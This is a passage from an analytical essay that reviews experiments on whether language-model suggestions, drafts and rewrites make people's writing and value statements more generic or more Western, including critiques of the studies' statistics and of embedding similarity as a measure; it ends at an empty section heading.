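The constraints probably also limit content, not only form. One of the four approaches the paper lists draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who suggests that values, unlike local preferences, are considerations that remain good across many standpoints. A process that applied this test could reject a duty because only one village recognises it. The paper presents this approach as optional.

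Their strongest point is that no method of elicitation is neutral. An organiser has to choose which questions to ask, and that choice assumes something about what is worth caring about. Free text also distorts, because people write slogans and respond to social pressure as well as stating their values. Edelman and colleagues add that after a long dialogue it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They make this criticism of methods that store values as unstructured text, but an MGE interview is also a long dialogue, and the layout of a card doesn't show who supplied its content. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

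### People who would otherwise go unheard

The argument that rewriting widens access doesn't depend on any theory of values. Enríquez and colleagues point out that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. A blank text box probably has a similar bias. A mother who writes with difficulty in the organiser's language may type "ask his uncle" and stop. If a chatbot replies in her own language, she can explain which uncle she means and why the decision is his.

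Her card should therefore be compared with three words or no answer at all, because the full answer that critics compare it with wouldn't exist.

Help from a model can also make a whole set of statements more varied by bringing in more participants, even if rewriting makes each pair of statements more alike. In an invented example, 80 fluent participants give answers with an average similarity of 0.6. Model help brings in another 20, whose answers have the same average similarity to each other but only 0.4 to those of the first 80. The average over all pairs falls to about 0.54. Rewriting would have to raise that average by more than 0.06 to make the full set more uniform than the original 80 answers. An organiser could measure the real values.

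The evidence for the access argument is limited, despite the argument's appeal. Enríquez and colleagues cite two studies on accessibility. Argyle and colleagues (2023) tested a model that suggested rephrasings during online conversations between political opponents. Encouragingly, the suggestions changed how people worded their views and improved mutual understanding without shifting their policy attitudes. But the study concerned political arguments, where the barrier was hostility rather than language or literacy. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) present a technical method for getting models to work in languages with little training data by drawing on their stronger English. Their paper is about what models can do, and doesn't show that more people take part.

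Enríquez and colleagues support the claim that models help citizens express their views more clearly by citing two papers on how well models argue about politics. They later cite one of these papers as a warning, since it found that model-written messages shift policy attitudes as effectively as human-written ones. None of these four studies, as they describe them, measured whether people who write little end up with more of their values recorded. They acknowledge that the evidence shows what can work in carefully designed settings, and that reliable performance in general use is unproven.

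The people with the most to gain from rewriting are also the most at risk of the homogenization that critics worry about, because a participant who types three words gives the model very little to go on besides its defaults. Enríquez and colleagues add that models perform worse in languages other than English.

She mostly needs the model to translate and ask a few good follow-up questions. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens articulate their views without speaking on their behalf. Translation and questions fit that description fairly well, but writing her card is closer to speaking for her. The access argument therefore supports the interview much more strongly than replacing her answers with a card, and an organiser can offer the interview without the card.

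## Whether writing suggestions move non-Western writers toward Western norms

A typing suggestion is the lightest help a model can give, because the writer can ignore it and keep typing. If suggestions alone make people's accounts of themselves more Western, an organiser has even more reason to distrust cards that a model writes outright. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether suggestions have this effect on writers in India and the United States. The participants wrote about foods, public figures and festivals, where culturally specific content is easy to spot, and wrote to a boss asking for leave, but they did not write value statements.

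### The India and United States experiment

The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, all lifelong residents of the country where they were born. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics correspond to the visible outer layers of Geert Hofstede's "onion" model of culture, which are symbols, heroes and rituals, and the email was meant to reach the values at its core.

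The study randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them. When a writer in the suggestion group paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept with the Tab key. The model's instructions included the topic but did not mention any country.

By default, the model's suggestions suited an American writer. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested to Indian participants was Western in all but one case. Since sushi is Japanese, "Western" here means roughly what an American might answer. In an earlier trial, the researchers added "Give American suggestions" to the instructions and saw little difference. Either way, the model started with Western suggestions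 and switched to Indian ones once the text included some Indian context.

The Indian participants weren't typical of India, since 85% had a degree and all used an English-language platform. They still differed from the Americans on eight of the ten values in a short survey. Self-direction was one of the two values on which the groups didn't differ, so this is a poor sample for detecting a pull toward autonomy, the value that models overused when they judged Reddit dilemmas.

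### How much the model wrote

On average, the model supplied 53% of the characters in an Indian participant's text and 42% in an American's. Participants accepted 1,476 of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, or 12.3%. That rate understates the model's influence because most of the suggestions they did not accept were on screen for less than half a second while they typed, and a single accepted suggestion could add ten words.

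The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 15.9% in the last third. People usually name their favourite food at the start and then explain why they like it, so the model probably influenced the explanation more than the choice.

A later study also found that Indians relied on the model more than Americans did. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the same tasks for 149 new participants, again using GPT-4o. The model supplied 44% of Indians' text and 18% of Americans'. Some participants had first seen a chart of the AI's supposed values, which lowered reliance. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 51% for Indians, close to the original result, and 22% for Americans, about half the original.

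A second claim, that Indians had to edit the suggestions more, is much weaker. Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. To test this gap, Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the tasks, calculated both percentages in each, and ran a t-test on the two sets of 100 results. They got p < 0.001 and a large effect size.

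However, the t-test counts each resample as a new observation, even though all the resamples come from the same essays. Its result therefore depends on how many resamples the researchers chose to draw. With 10,000, t would have been about 64 instead of 6.5. The spread of the resampled percentages, 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans, already estimates the uncertainty in each percentage. The uncertainty in the gap is then about √(4.2² + 4.8²) = 6.4 points, and a gap of 4.1 points is well within that.

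Gao and colleagues counted edited suggestions as a share of all suggestions shown, and got similar figures for Indians and Americans (7.9% and 6.0%). Even a real gap wouldn't necessarily mean that the suggestions suited Indians less, because people who accept more suggestions have more chances to edit one.

The claim that Americans benefited more has a related problem. Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could easily be chance. Americans appeared to benefit more only when the researchers divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted, which lowers the score of anyone who accepts many. The researchers left out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions, but this only partly fixes the problem.

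### Whether the essays became more alike

Agarwal and colleagues computed the embedding similarity of every pair of essays on the same topic. The average between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when both writers worked unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions. Similarity also rose within each country.

The reported significance of these rises is far too high, because the tests treat every pair of essays as an independent observation. The 24 Indians who wrote unaided produce 276 pairs per topic, or 1,104 across the four topics. One of them, for example, chose the mathematician Terence Tao as a favourite public figure, and that essay appears in 23 pairs. If it is unlike the rest, it lowers the similarity of all 23.

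A rough correction keeps the reported effect size d (the rise divided by the spread of the scores) and counts people instead of pairs, using

t ≈ d × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people without and with suggestions. By convention, a t of about 2 is the threshold for significance.

| Essays compared | Effect size d | Pairs | Reported t | People | Rough t, counting people |
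| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indians with Indians | 0.26 | 3,624 | 7.2 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Americans with Americans | 0.33 | 3,248 | 9.5 | 58 | 1.3 |
| Indians with Americans | 0.44 | 6,960 | 17.9 | 118 | 2.4 |

The true values could be higher or lower, depending on how much individual writers stand out and whether the same ones stand out on every topic. A proper test would randomly reassign people to the two conditions many times and check how often chance produced a rise this large. Based on these rough figures, the convergence between countries is probably real, but the rises within each country are less certain than they look.

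Text length can also distort the similarity score. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that, with one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. Length is unlikely to explain the result here, because the essays in all four groups were of similar length. This study also compared groups at one point in time with embeddings from a commercial service, and Liu and Shu, who reviewed 31 studies of homogenization, rated none with that design at risk of this distortion.

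They also give a more relevant warning, based on two political forums where comments became more similar in weeks with big news because people were discussing the same events. They found no sign that people were writing about those events in a more similar way. Essays about food would likewise become more alike if a few more people chose pizza, even if everyone's style stayed the same.

Agarwal and colleagues partly get around this by training a simple classifier to guess each writer's country from the embeddings. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. So suggestions made essays from different countries harder to tell apart, but the classifier could still usually identify the country. The study didn't ask human readers to guess.

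For the leave emails alone, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", since 36 of the 65 aided writers were Indian. The significance test treats five overlapping training runs as independent, but the drop is still unlikely to be due to chance when emails are counted instead (z ≈ 2.9). This is the strongest single result in the paper. People don't name favourite dishes in leave requests, so a change of topic can't easily explain the drop.

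The researchers also retrained the classifier on random subsets of the numbers in each embedding, some with as few as 12 of the original 3,072. The gap between aided and unaided essays persisted, which they take as a sign that the style changed more deeply than by losing references to Indian things. That inference would be weak even with more data, because an embedding spreads information about an essay's subject over many numbers, and a random subset may still contain some information about whether the essay is about biryani.

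### Food, festivals and public figures

The examples show more clearly what details might be lost. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with suggestions, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and described family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth. One essay on biryani written without suggestions explained the Malabar style, its nutmeg, and the raita, lemon pickle and date chutney that go with it. One written with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice.

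Agarwal and colleagues call this a Western gaze, meaning that Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider would. A person who grew up with biryani has little reason to tell other Indians that it is aromatic. But these participants were writing in English for American researchers. Even the unaided writer explained that the Mughals are supposed to have brought biryani to India, which also looks like a remark for outsiders.

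The paired essays come from different people, so they can't show what either writer would have written in the other condition. The researchers coded the essays by hand but give no count of how many lost such details, and some of their own examples of aided essays contain them. One aided essay on Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, describes an early bath, prayers at home and a dish the family offers to its deities before eating. Another on Pongal, a harvest festival, names the sun god, three separate days and the patterns people draw outside their homes.

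The evidence that suggestions changed what people chose is weaker still. Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions and none did without them, but chance alone would put all three in the group with suggestions about one time in five. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who wrote with them, almost the same share.

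The paper's text and appendix give different results for public figures. According to the text, the share of Indians who chose an Indian figure was 54% without suggestions (13 of 24) and 44% with them (16 of 36). But the appendix lists every choice, and 23 of the 36 participants who had suggestions chose an Indian figure (64%). The list contains 16 different Indian names, so the researchers seem to have counted names instead of people. With the correct count, the share is higher with suggestions than without. A ten-point change in either direction means little in groups this small, but the data don't support the idea that suggestions steered people to Western celebrities.

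The paper opens with a drawing of a user who plans to write about the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan but switches to Sylvester Stallone when the model suggests him. Two Indian participants who had AI suggestions wrote about Stallone, and none without suggestions did. But the researchers found no case in the logs in which an Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity the model offered. Five participants with suggestions chose Shah Rukh Khan.

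### A pull toward Western text or toward generic text

Suggestions seem to have affected how writers described their subjects more than which subjects they chose. This fits a pull toward generic text at least as well as a pull toward Western norms, and the rest of the data can help distinguish the two.

Americans' essays became more alike with suggestions, by about as much as Indians' did. Americans can't have been moving from another culture toward their own, so this part of the effect, if it is real, must be generic. Liu and Shu's reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser gives firmer evidence of a generic effect. Writers who saw one AI-generated idea for a short story produced stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers, and the result held with all three embedding models they tried in the reanalysis.

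The effect on the leave emails also looks generic. The model's common suggestions for them included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", and Agarwal and colleagues describe the suggestions for this task as generic. Yet this was the task on which the classifier could no longer identify the writer's country. These stock phrases come from English business correspondence, which Indian office workers also write, so they are not clearly Western.

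To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared unaided essays from one country with aided essays from the other. Suggestions made Indians' essays more similar to unaided American essays (d = 0.22), and Americans' essays more similar to unaided Indian essays (d = 0.12). Both effects could occur if suggestions simply made essays more generic, because generic text slightly resembles everyone's writing. Only the amount by which the first effect exceeds the second suggests a shift toward Western writing, and the paper doesn't test whether that difference is more than chance. Using the rough count of people above, neither effect would be significant on its own (t of about 0.8 and 0.5). Indians also accepted more of the model's text, which would change their essays more even if the text were equally foreign to both groups.

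A better comparison would test whether aided Indian essays moved closer to unaided American essays than to unaided Indian ones. The experiment produced the essays needed for this, but the paper doesn't report the result.

The vocabulary results give some evidence that suggestions move Indian writers toward Western norms. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more often than Americans did. Suggestions made the Indians' vocabulary as varied as the Americans', which hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues present this as convergence on an American style, but it could equally be that suggestions help people writing in a second language find words, which few of them would regard as a cultural loss. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the overall convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

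Gao and colleagues can't determine which way the suggestions moved writers, because everyone in their study had them. They did find a lot of generic text. Across the essays on food and festivals, 43% mentioned community or celebration without much detail, such as "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family" at Diwali. Most leave requests cited a family emergency or personal matters, and only 16% gave a specific reason. Some of this vagueness may have nothing to do with the model, since few people tell a boss more than they need to, and they have even less reason to when the boss is imaginary.

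It is therefore plausible that the suggestions move writers toward Western norms, and the model's defaults were plainly American, but the experiment gives better evidence that the suggestions move writers toward generic prose. Even if the suggestions were equally generic for everyone, Indian participants could lose more of what is distinctive in their writing, because they took more of their text from the model in both studies.

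### Japanese and American emails

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested a different language and newer models in a preregistered experiment with 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers. Participants wrote in their native languages, so writing in a second language can't explain their results, as it might the Indian ones.

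The researchers used the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context communication, in which people leave much unsaid and soften requests to protect the relationship, and low-context communication, in which they state things directly. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could click a button to get a complete draft and edit it. One draft was in a high-context style and the other in a low-context style. A bilingual coder then counted markers of indirectness, apology and polite request per 100 words.

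When writing unaided, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans, as expected. Japanese participants used 3.70 fewer markers per 100 words with a low-context draft, while Americans used 4.90 more with a high-context draft. Drafts in a group's usual style changed its rate by only about half a marker or less.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have most influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Simple arithmetic might explain the pattern, though. In every condition, the draft supplied on average 87% to 95% of the words in the final email. If a writer keeps a share r of the draft, then roughly

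shift = r × (draft's score − writer's own score)

so a draft that is further from the writer's own style produces a bigger shift, even if people resist every draft equally. Suppose a Japanese writer's usual score is 6, an American's is 3, and both keep 90% of a draft that scores 2. Their emails will score 2.4 and 2.1, and the difference between them will have shrunk from 3 to 0.3. In the experiment, a participant's own unaided score told the researchers almost nothing about how their aided emails would score, which fits this account. (Each email was about a different situation, so the link might have been weak anyway.)

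In the experiment, people moved toward whichever norms the draft followed. An American given a Japanese-style draft apologises more, which involves no Western bias. Whether people in Japan drift toward American norms in practice therefore depends on what models write for them by default. The experiment used deliberately extreme drafts. The researchers generated 54 candidates with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then chose the pairs with the greatest contrast.

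The full set of candidate drafts shows the models' defaults better. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 politeness markers per 100 words, and drafts from English prompts averaged 7.8, so the models adapted at least partly to the language of the request. This is some reason to expect that models will move participants less toward Western norms when they answer in their own language, though the comparison covers only politeness in office emails.

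The American sample may also be unusually receptive to AI. The analysis included only people who asked for a draft both times, which was 97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans. Some of those who didn't ask said they wanted to write what they really felt, or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

### From essays and emails to value statements

The festival essays are the closest of these texts to value statements. An essay about Diwali that leaves out the goddess loses the same sort of content as a mother's value card that leaves out the uncle. The leave email resembles a value statement less, even though it was the task meant to elicit values, because it shows how people address a boss. A person can change from an apologetic style to a direct one without changing what they care about.

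Gao and colleagues compared the suggestions with GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey and found that most were neutral toward those answers. A ten-word suggestion about food rarely expresses a view on religion or trust. A suggested answer to "What matters to you here?" might well express one, and it might also affect what the participant thinks. Gao and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and colleagues in which suggestions from an opinionated model shifted people's views on social topics.

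Participants' effort may also differ. Agarwal and colleagues paid people two dollars to write four short texts, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. Someone who volunteers for a consultation on a subject they care about might try harder. But value elicitation sometimes uses paid panels too, and all 500 participants in the US trial of Moral Graph Elicitation came from one.

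A model that writes value cards also has a whole conversation to draw on, so the first guess of Christmas is weak evidence of what would appear on an Indian participant's card. The Japanese experiment resembles value cards in that participants received a finished text and mostly kept it. However, everyone in a given condition and situation got the same draft, which used nothing they had written, so the experiment's retention rates can't show how many people would accept a card based on their own answers.

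The Diwali examples are the most relevant to value statements. The model completed the festival's name after the aided writer typed "Di", so its later suggestions were for an essay about an Indian festival. The finished essay still left out the goddess and described lights, sweets and family gatherings. A text can keep its Indian subject and still have mostly generic details. With such a tool, a mother who types that she would send for her husband's elder brother would probably keep him in her answer. But the model would be likely to finish her reason for her, perhaps with "because family support is important", before she had explained that the decision is his to make.

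## Whether rewriting changes meaning or only style

Two studies that compared people's texts with models' rewrites of them seem to disagree. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rewriting makes people's styles more alike but preserves what they mean. Nature Human Behaviour published it in August 2026. Its team includes all three people who wrote the review that critics of rewriting draw on. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rewriting changes what people mean, and pushes everyone in much the same direction.

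Neither study involved asking people what they value. Their texts are mostly stories, abstracts, speeches, Facebook posts and opinion essays, so the results apply to value statements only by analogy.

### Evidence that the content survives

Sourati and colleagues analysed over 880,000 texts, but models rewrote only a small fraction of them. Nearly 780,000 are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward, which the researchers used to compare how much writing varied before and after ChatGPT's release. Variation fell in all three collections. Because this comparison uses different texts from different months, it can't measure how a model changes an individual text.

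For the rewriting experiment, the researchers took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rephrased the texts and, separately, corrected their syntax and grammar. GPT-3.5 also followed ten other prompts, such as requests for plainer or more formal wording. The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five features, including the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They compared how much the scores varied across texts before and after rewriting.

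They report that variance fell by 21–50%, but the results in their main table are a little more mixed. The table covers twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, though in one of those ten it fell by only 18%. In the eleventh, the fall could be due to chance. In the twelfth, where Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

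This measure concerns style, since a statement about an uncle's authority and one about a boy's curiosity can have equally complex sentences. Several of the features also depend on a text's length, so variance might fall partly because rewritten texts are more similar in length. The average scores rose after ChatGPT's release, while the variation between texts fell. SCIMEX's summary for journalists, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), incorrectly reports that heavier use of models reduced the complexity of language.

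The main evidence that rewriting preserves meaning comes from embedding similarity. The researchers compared each original with its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated how similar the information was in 20 pairs of Reddit stories. The average rating was 2.97 out of 3, where 3 means only minor differences. These ratings suggest that rewriting preserves the plots of short stories, but 20 pairs of fictional stories are weak evidence that it preserves moral claims.

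### Evidence that the meaning moves

Abdulhai and colleagues ran two relevant experiments. In one, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of their text.

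Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative difference, so the shares could be, for example, 51% and 30%.

This result is weak evidence about rewriting. People chose how heavily to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The model also wrote much of the heavy users' text from scratch, whereas a value card starts from answers the participant has already given. Essays by light users resembled those written without the model.

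The other experiment did test rewriting, using 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised their essay in response to an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, which let them compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

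In a plot of the essays' embeddings before and after revision, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions generally moved the essays further, all in a similar direction, and into a region of the plot where no human-written essay lay.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that meaning shifted even when models were told to edit only the grammar. But in the version it describes, the models also received the expert's comments, which could ask for better claims and evidence, so a model that changed the content may have been following those comments. With one embedding model, grammar edits shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments and by 0.033 to 0.042 with them.

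The paper also tests "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these is to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which permits almost any change. Measured with a second embedding model, these rewrites moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.35, compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 for grammar edits. The evidence for a large shift is therefore much better for rewriting than for proofreading. This is a problem for value elicitation, because writing a value card is much closer to rewriting.

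Under the "minimal" prompt, models also used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a shift from first-person writing to an impersonal, academic style. This shift could change the content of a value statement. For example, rewriting "We ask his uncle" as "consulting family members is important" would turn a description of what one family does into general advice.

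Claude Haiku clearly changed the meaning of a student's essay when told to edit it for grammar. The student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This reversed the student's reason and turned a doubt about the cars into a question of timing. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the conclusions of essays, but they give examples and no count, so we don't know how often this happens.

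### How both results can hold

The two studies used different models, texts and prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. But both findings could be true even of the same texts, because each rewrite can stay close to its original while removing what distinguished that original from the others.

Suppose we describe each parent's statement in the homework example with two numbers. The first measures the content the parents share, such as wanting the boy to do his work. The second measures cultural content, and is positive if the parent says the father's elder brother should settle the matter and negative if the parent says the boy's own interests should. The mother's statement is (10, 3) and the father's is (10, −3). A model rewrites both as (10, 0).

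Each rewrite's similarity to its original is 10/√109, or about 0.96. Rewriting raises the similarity between the two parents from (100 − 9)/109, or about 0.83, to 1. Both rewrites would pass a test that requires a score of at least 0.95, but nobody could tell from the rewrites which parent was which.

A different rewrite might keep everything the parents said and add the same formal style to both statements. We can represent that style with a third number, which is 0 in the originals and 4 in the rewrites.

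| Rewrite | Mother | Father | Similarity to own original | Similarity between parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (10, 3, 0) | (10, −3, 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Removes cultural content | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Adds a shared style | (10, 3, 4) | (10, −3, 4) | 0.93 | 0.86 |

When embedding similarity is used to measure how well a rewrite preserves meaning, the rewrite that removes the cultural content scores higher than the one that keeps it, so an organiser who used that score to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

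In the last row, adding a shared style moves both statements in the same direction, as the models moved the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' plots. The plots show only the two dimensions along which the texts vary most, and a consistent change in formality could easily be one of them. A shift in a common direction therefore doesn't show that the models changed anyone's meaning. The reversed argument about self-driving cars is better evidence of a change in meaning, though it is a single case.

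How high would a similarity score have to be to rule out the loss of every difference? Suppose an organiser replaced all participants' statements with one identical text. If there are many participants and the average similarity between their originals is s, the highest average score this text could get is about √s. (The best single text would point in the average direction of all the originals. If each original is an arrow of length 1, their average has a length of about √s, which is also its average similarity to them.)

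| Average similarity between different people's originals | Best average score for one identical text |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

Whether 0.95 is a demanding standard therefore depends on how similar different people's texts score to one another. Indian and American essays in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had an average similarity of about 0.5, so a score of 0.95 there would show that much of what distinguished people had survived. But Sourati and colleagues used an older OpenAI embedding model that tends to give high scores even to unrelated texts, often 0.7 or more. With that model, several hundred answers to the same question might well average 0.9, in which case a score of 0.95 would show little.

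The stories in their experiment answered many different prompts, so a single text substituted for all of them could not have scored 0.95. In a consultation, everyone answers the same few questions, so a single text is more likely to score high against all the originals. An organiser who reports how similar the rewrites are to the originals should also report how similar the originals were to each other.

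### Moral and political texts

Two of Sourati and colleagues' datasets are closer to value statements. One contains the Facebook posts of 2,691 people who had also completed a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other contains speeches by 710 members of the US Congress.

The researchers trained classifiers on the original texts to predict the writers' characteristics, such as whether they scored high or low on each moral concern. Then they ran the same classifiers on rewritten texts. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

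| What the classifier guessed | Chance | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Share of the gain over chance that was lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral concerns | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Political party | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 85% |

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting lowered the classifiers' performance by an average of 6 points across all traits. This is a large fall for classifiers that were not much better than chance to begin with. For moral concerns, rewriting removed about half of their advantage over chance, although care became easier to infer. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might find new clues. The results therefore show that the old clues became less useful, but some of the information may still be there.

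After rewriting, classifiers also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse, and they more often overestimated than underestimated the strength of people's moral concerns. The speeches come from many decades, so modernized wording may account for part of the shift toward Democratic labels.

The researchers then checked whether the rewritten statements still contained the words usually associated with a writer's moral concerns. People who cared more about purity used more religious words, and the correlation was 0.21 both before and after rewriting. This is some evidence against the critics, who would expect religious words to be among the first to disappear.

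The paper lists other links as lost, such as the one between fairness and words about authority, but not every loss on the list is convincing. The researchers count the correlation between loyalty and words about friends as lost because it was not statistically significant after rewriting, but it fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, which is hardly evidence that rewriting erased anything. The lack of significance may also be an error, since the confidence interval printed with the second figure is identical to the one for a different trait and is not centred on 0.060.

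Changes of stance are more serious. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares people's posts on political topics with versions generated by language models, using a classifier to label the stance of each. In one set of results on abortion, 1.69% of posts in favour became posts against, while 16.64% of posts against became posts in favour. At these rates, 100 posts on each side would become about 115 in favour and 85 against. Some of these changes are probably labelling errors, and the classifier may make different errors on a model's prose than on people's. The results are still a reason for concern about Moral Graph Elicitation, which used a question about abortion in its US trial.

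Rewriting can also keep a person's position but drop the reasons for it. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, reports a large decrease in premises, the sentences that give reasons for a claim. The models shortened the texts and often merged sentences, so some of the reasons may survive inside longer sentences. A rewrite of the mother's statement could drop the premise that explains why the uncle has the right to decide.

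Studies agree less about tone. In *CLEAR*, Llama 3.1 tended to make arguments more neutral, though only slightly on average. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models used more emotional words, both positive and negative. It is therefore too early to assume that rewriting always makes statements blander.

### Regional and second-language English

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested whether models keep expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They compiled a list of 108 such expressions, including "prepone" and "respected sir". They then had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles to make them more professional and grammatical. Some of the texts were American, for comparison.

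The models removed 53% of the listed expressions. They removed 71.5% of those that convey politeness or social position, 56% of grammatical features such as "discuss about", and 37% of distinctive vocabulary. The paper's headline figure is only about 10%, apparently because it averages over all the texts, most of which contained no listed expressions to remove.

Some of these losses matter more than others. "Take necessary action" means much the same as "do the needful". But replacing "respected sir" with "hello" removes the writer's deference to the reader. For someone whose values include deference to elders or superiors, that deference is part of the content.

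Embedding similarity was a misleading measure of the losses, because across the five models, higher average similarity to the originals went with more removed expressions. The model with the highest score, 0.86, removed the most, and the model with the lowest, 0.59, removed the fewest. A score of 0.59 is strangely low for a light edit, so that model may have added commentary that repeated the original wording. Comparing individual texts, Navneet and colleagues found that the removal of expressions explained only 6% of the variation in similarity. They did not ask speakers of these varieties what the changes meant to them.

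*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines academic abstracts for signs of the author's native language, or L1. Rewriting made the native language harder to identify, even in recent abstracts that may already have passed through a model. After rewriting, the classifier missed more abstracts by Chinese authors, but it was right more often when it attributed an abstract to a Chinese author. This suggests that only the most distinctive abstracts remained recognizable.

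The classifier also correctly labelled more of the American abstracts after GPT-4o rewrote them. The researchers suggest that it was now labelling other groups' abstracts as American too. The rewrites may have sounded American, or the classifier may have defaulted to "American" when it found no sign of another language. The same ambiguity arose with writing suggestions. Many signs of a native language are also grammatical errors that writers would be glad to lose, so this study is weaker evidence of cultural loss than the one on regional expressions.

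### Whether any measure would detect the loss of a duty or an authority

Suppose the mother writes that her husband's elder brother must decide, and a model changes this to "involve a trusted relative". The table shows roughly how this change would affect each measure.

| Measure | Used by | Likely response to the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity to the original | Sourati and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues, Navneet and colleagues | A small fall, with no indication of what changed |
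| Variance in complexity | Sourati and colleagues | Almost none |
| Counts of words by category | Sourati and colleagues | Little, since "brother" and "relative" both concern family |
| Stance for or against | Abdulhai and colleagues, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* | None, if she still wants the boy to do his homework |
| Number of premises | *CLEAR* | None, unless a whole reason disappears |
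| List of regional expressions | Navneet and colleagues | None, unless the list includes her term for the uncle |

None of these measures would reliably detect that the rewrite removed the uncle's authority. The list of expressions comes closest, because it checks for items that a rewrite should keep. But it was compiled in advance from research on regional English, and no such list could anticipate every family's duties.

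A better test would have someone familiar with the participant's culture list the culturally specific content in the original answer before seeing the rewrite, then check how much of it remains. This takes more work than computing a similarity score, but a few hundred statements would be enough to estimate how often such content disappears. It could disappear often even if core content survives, as Sourati and colleagues found, or rarely even if meaning shifts, as Abdulhai and colleagues found.

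## What value cards keep and drop from participants' answers

Klingefjord and colleagues print the full interview behind one value card, so readers can compare the card with what the participant said. The participant is the Christian woman who answered the abortion question and recalled thinking she was pregnant at college. She isn't typical, because when the researchers had a language model rate how ideological people's opening answers were, hers scored highest of all the answers to that question. They present the interview as a success in which the chatbot uncovered the value behind a hard-line answer.

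### One interview and its card

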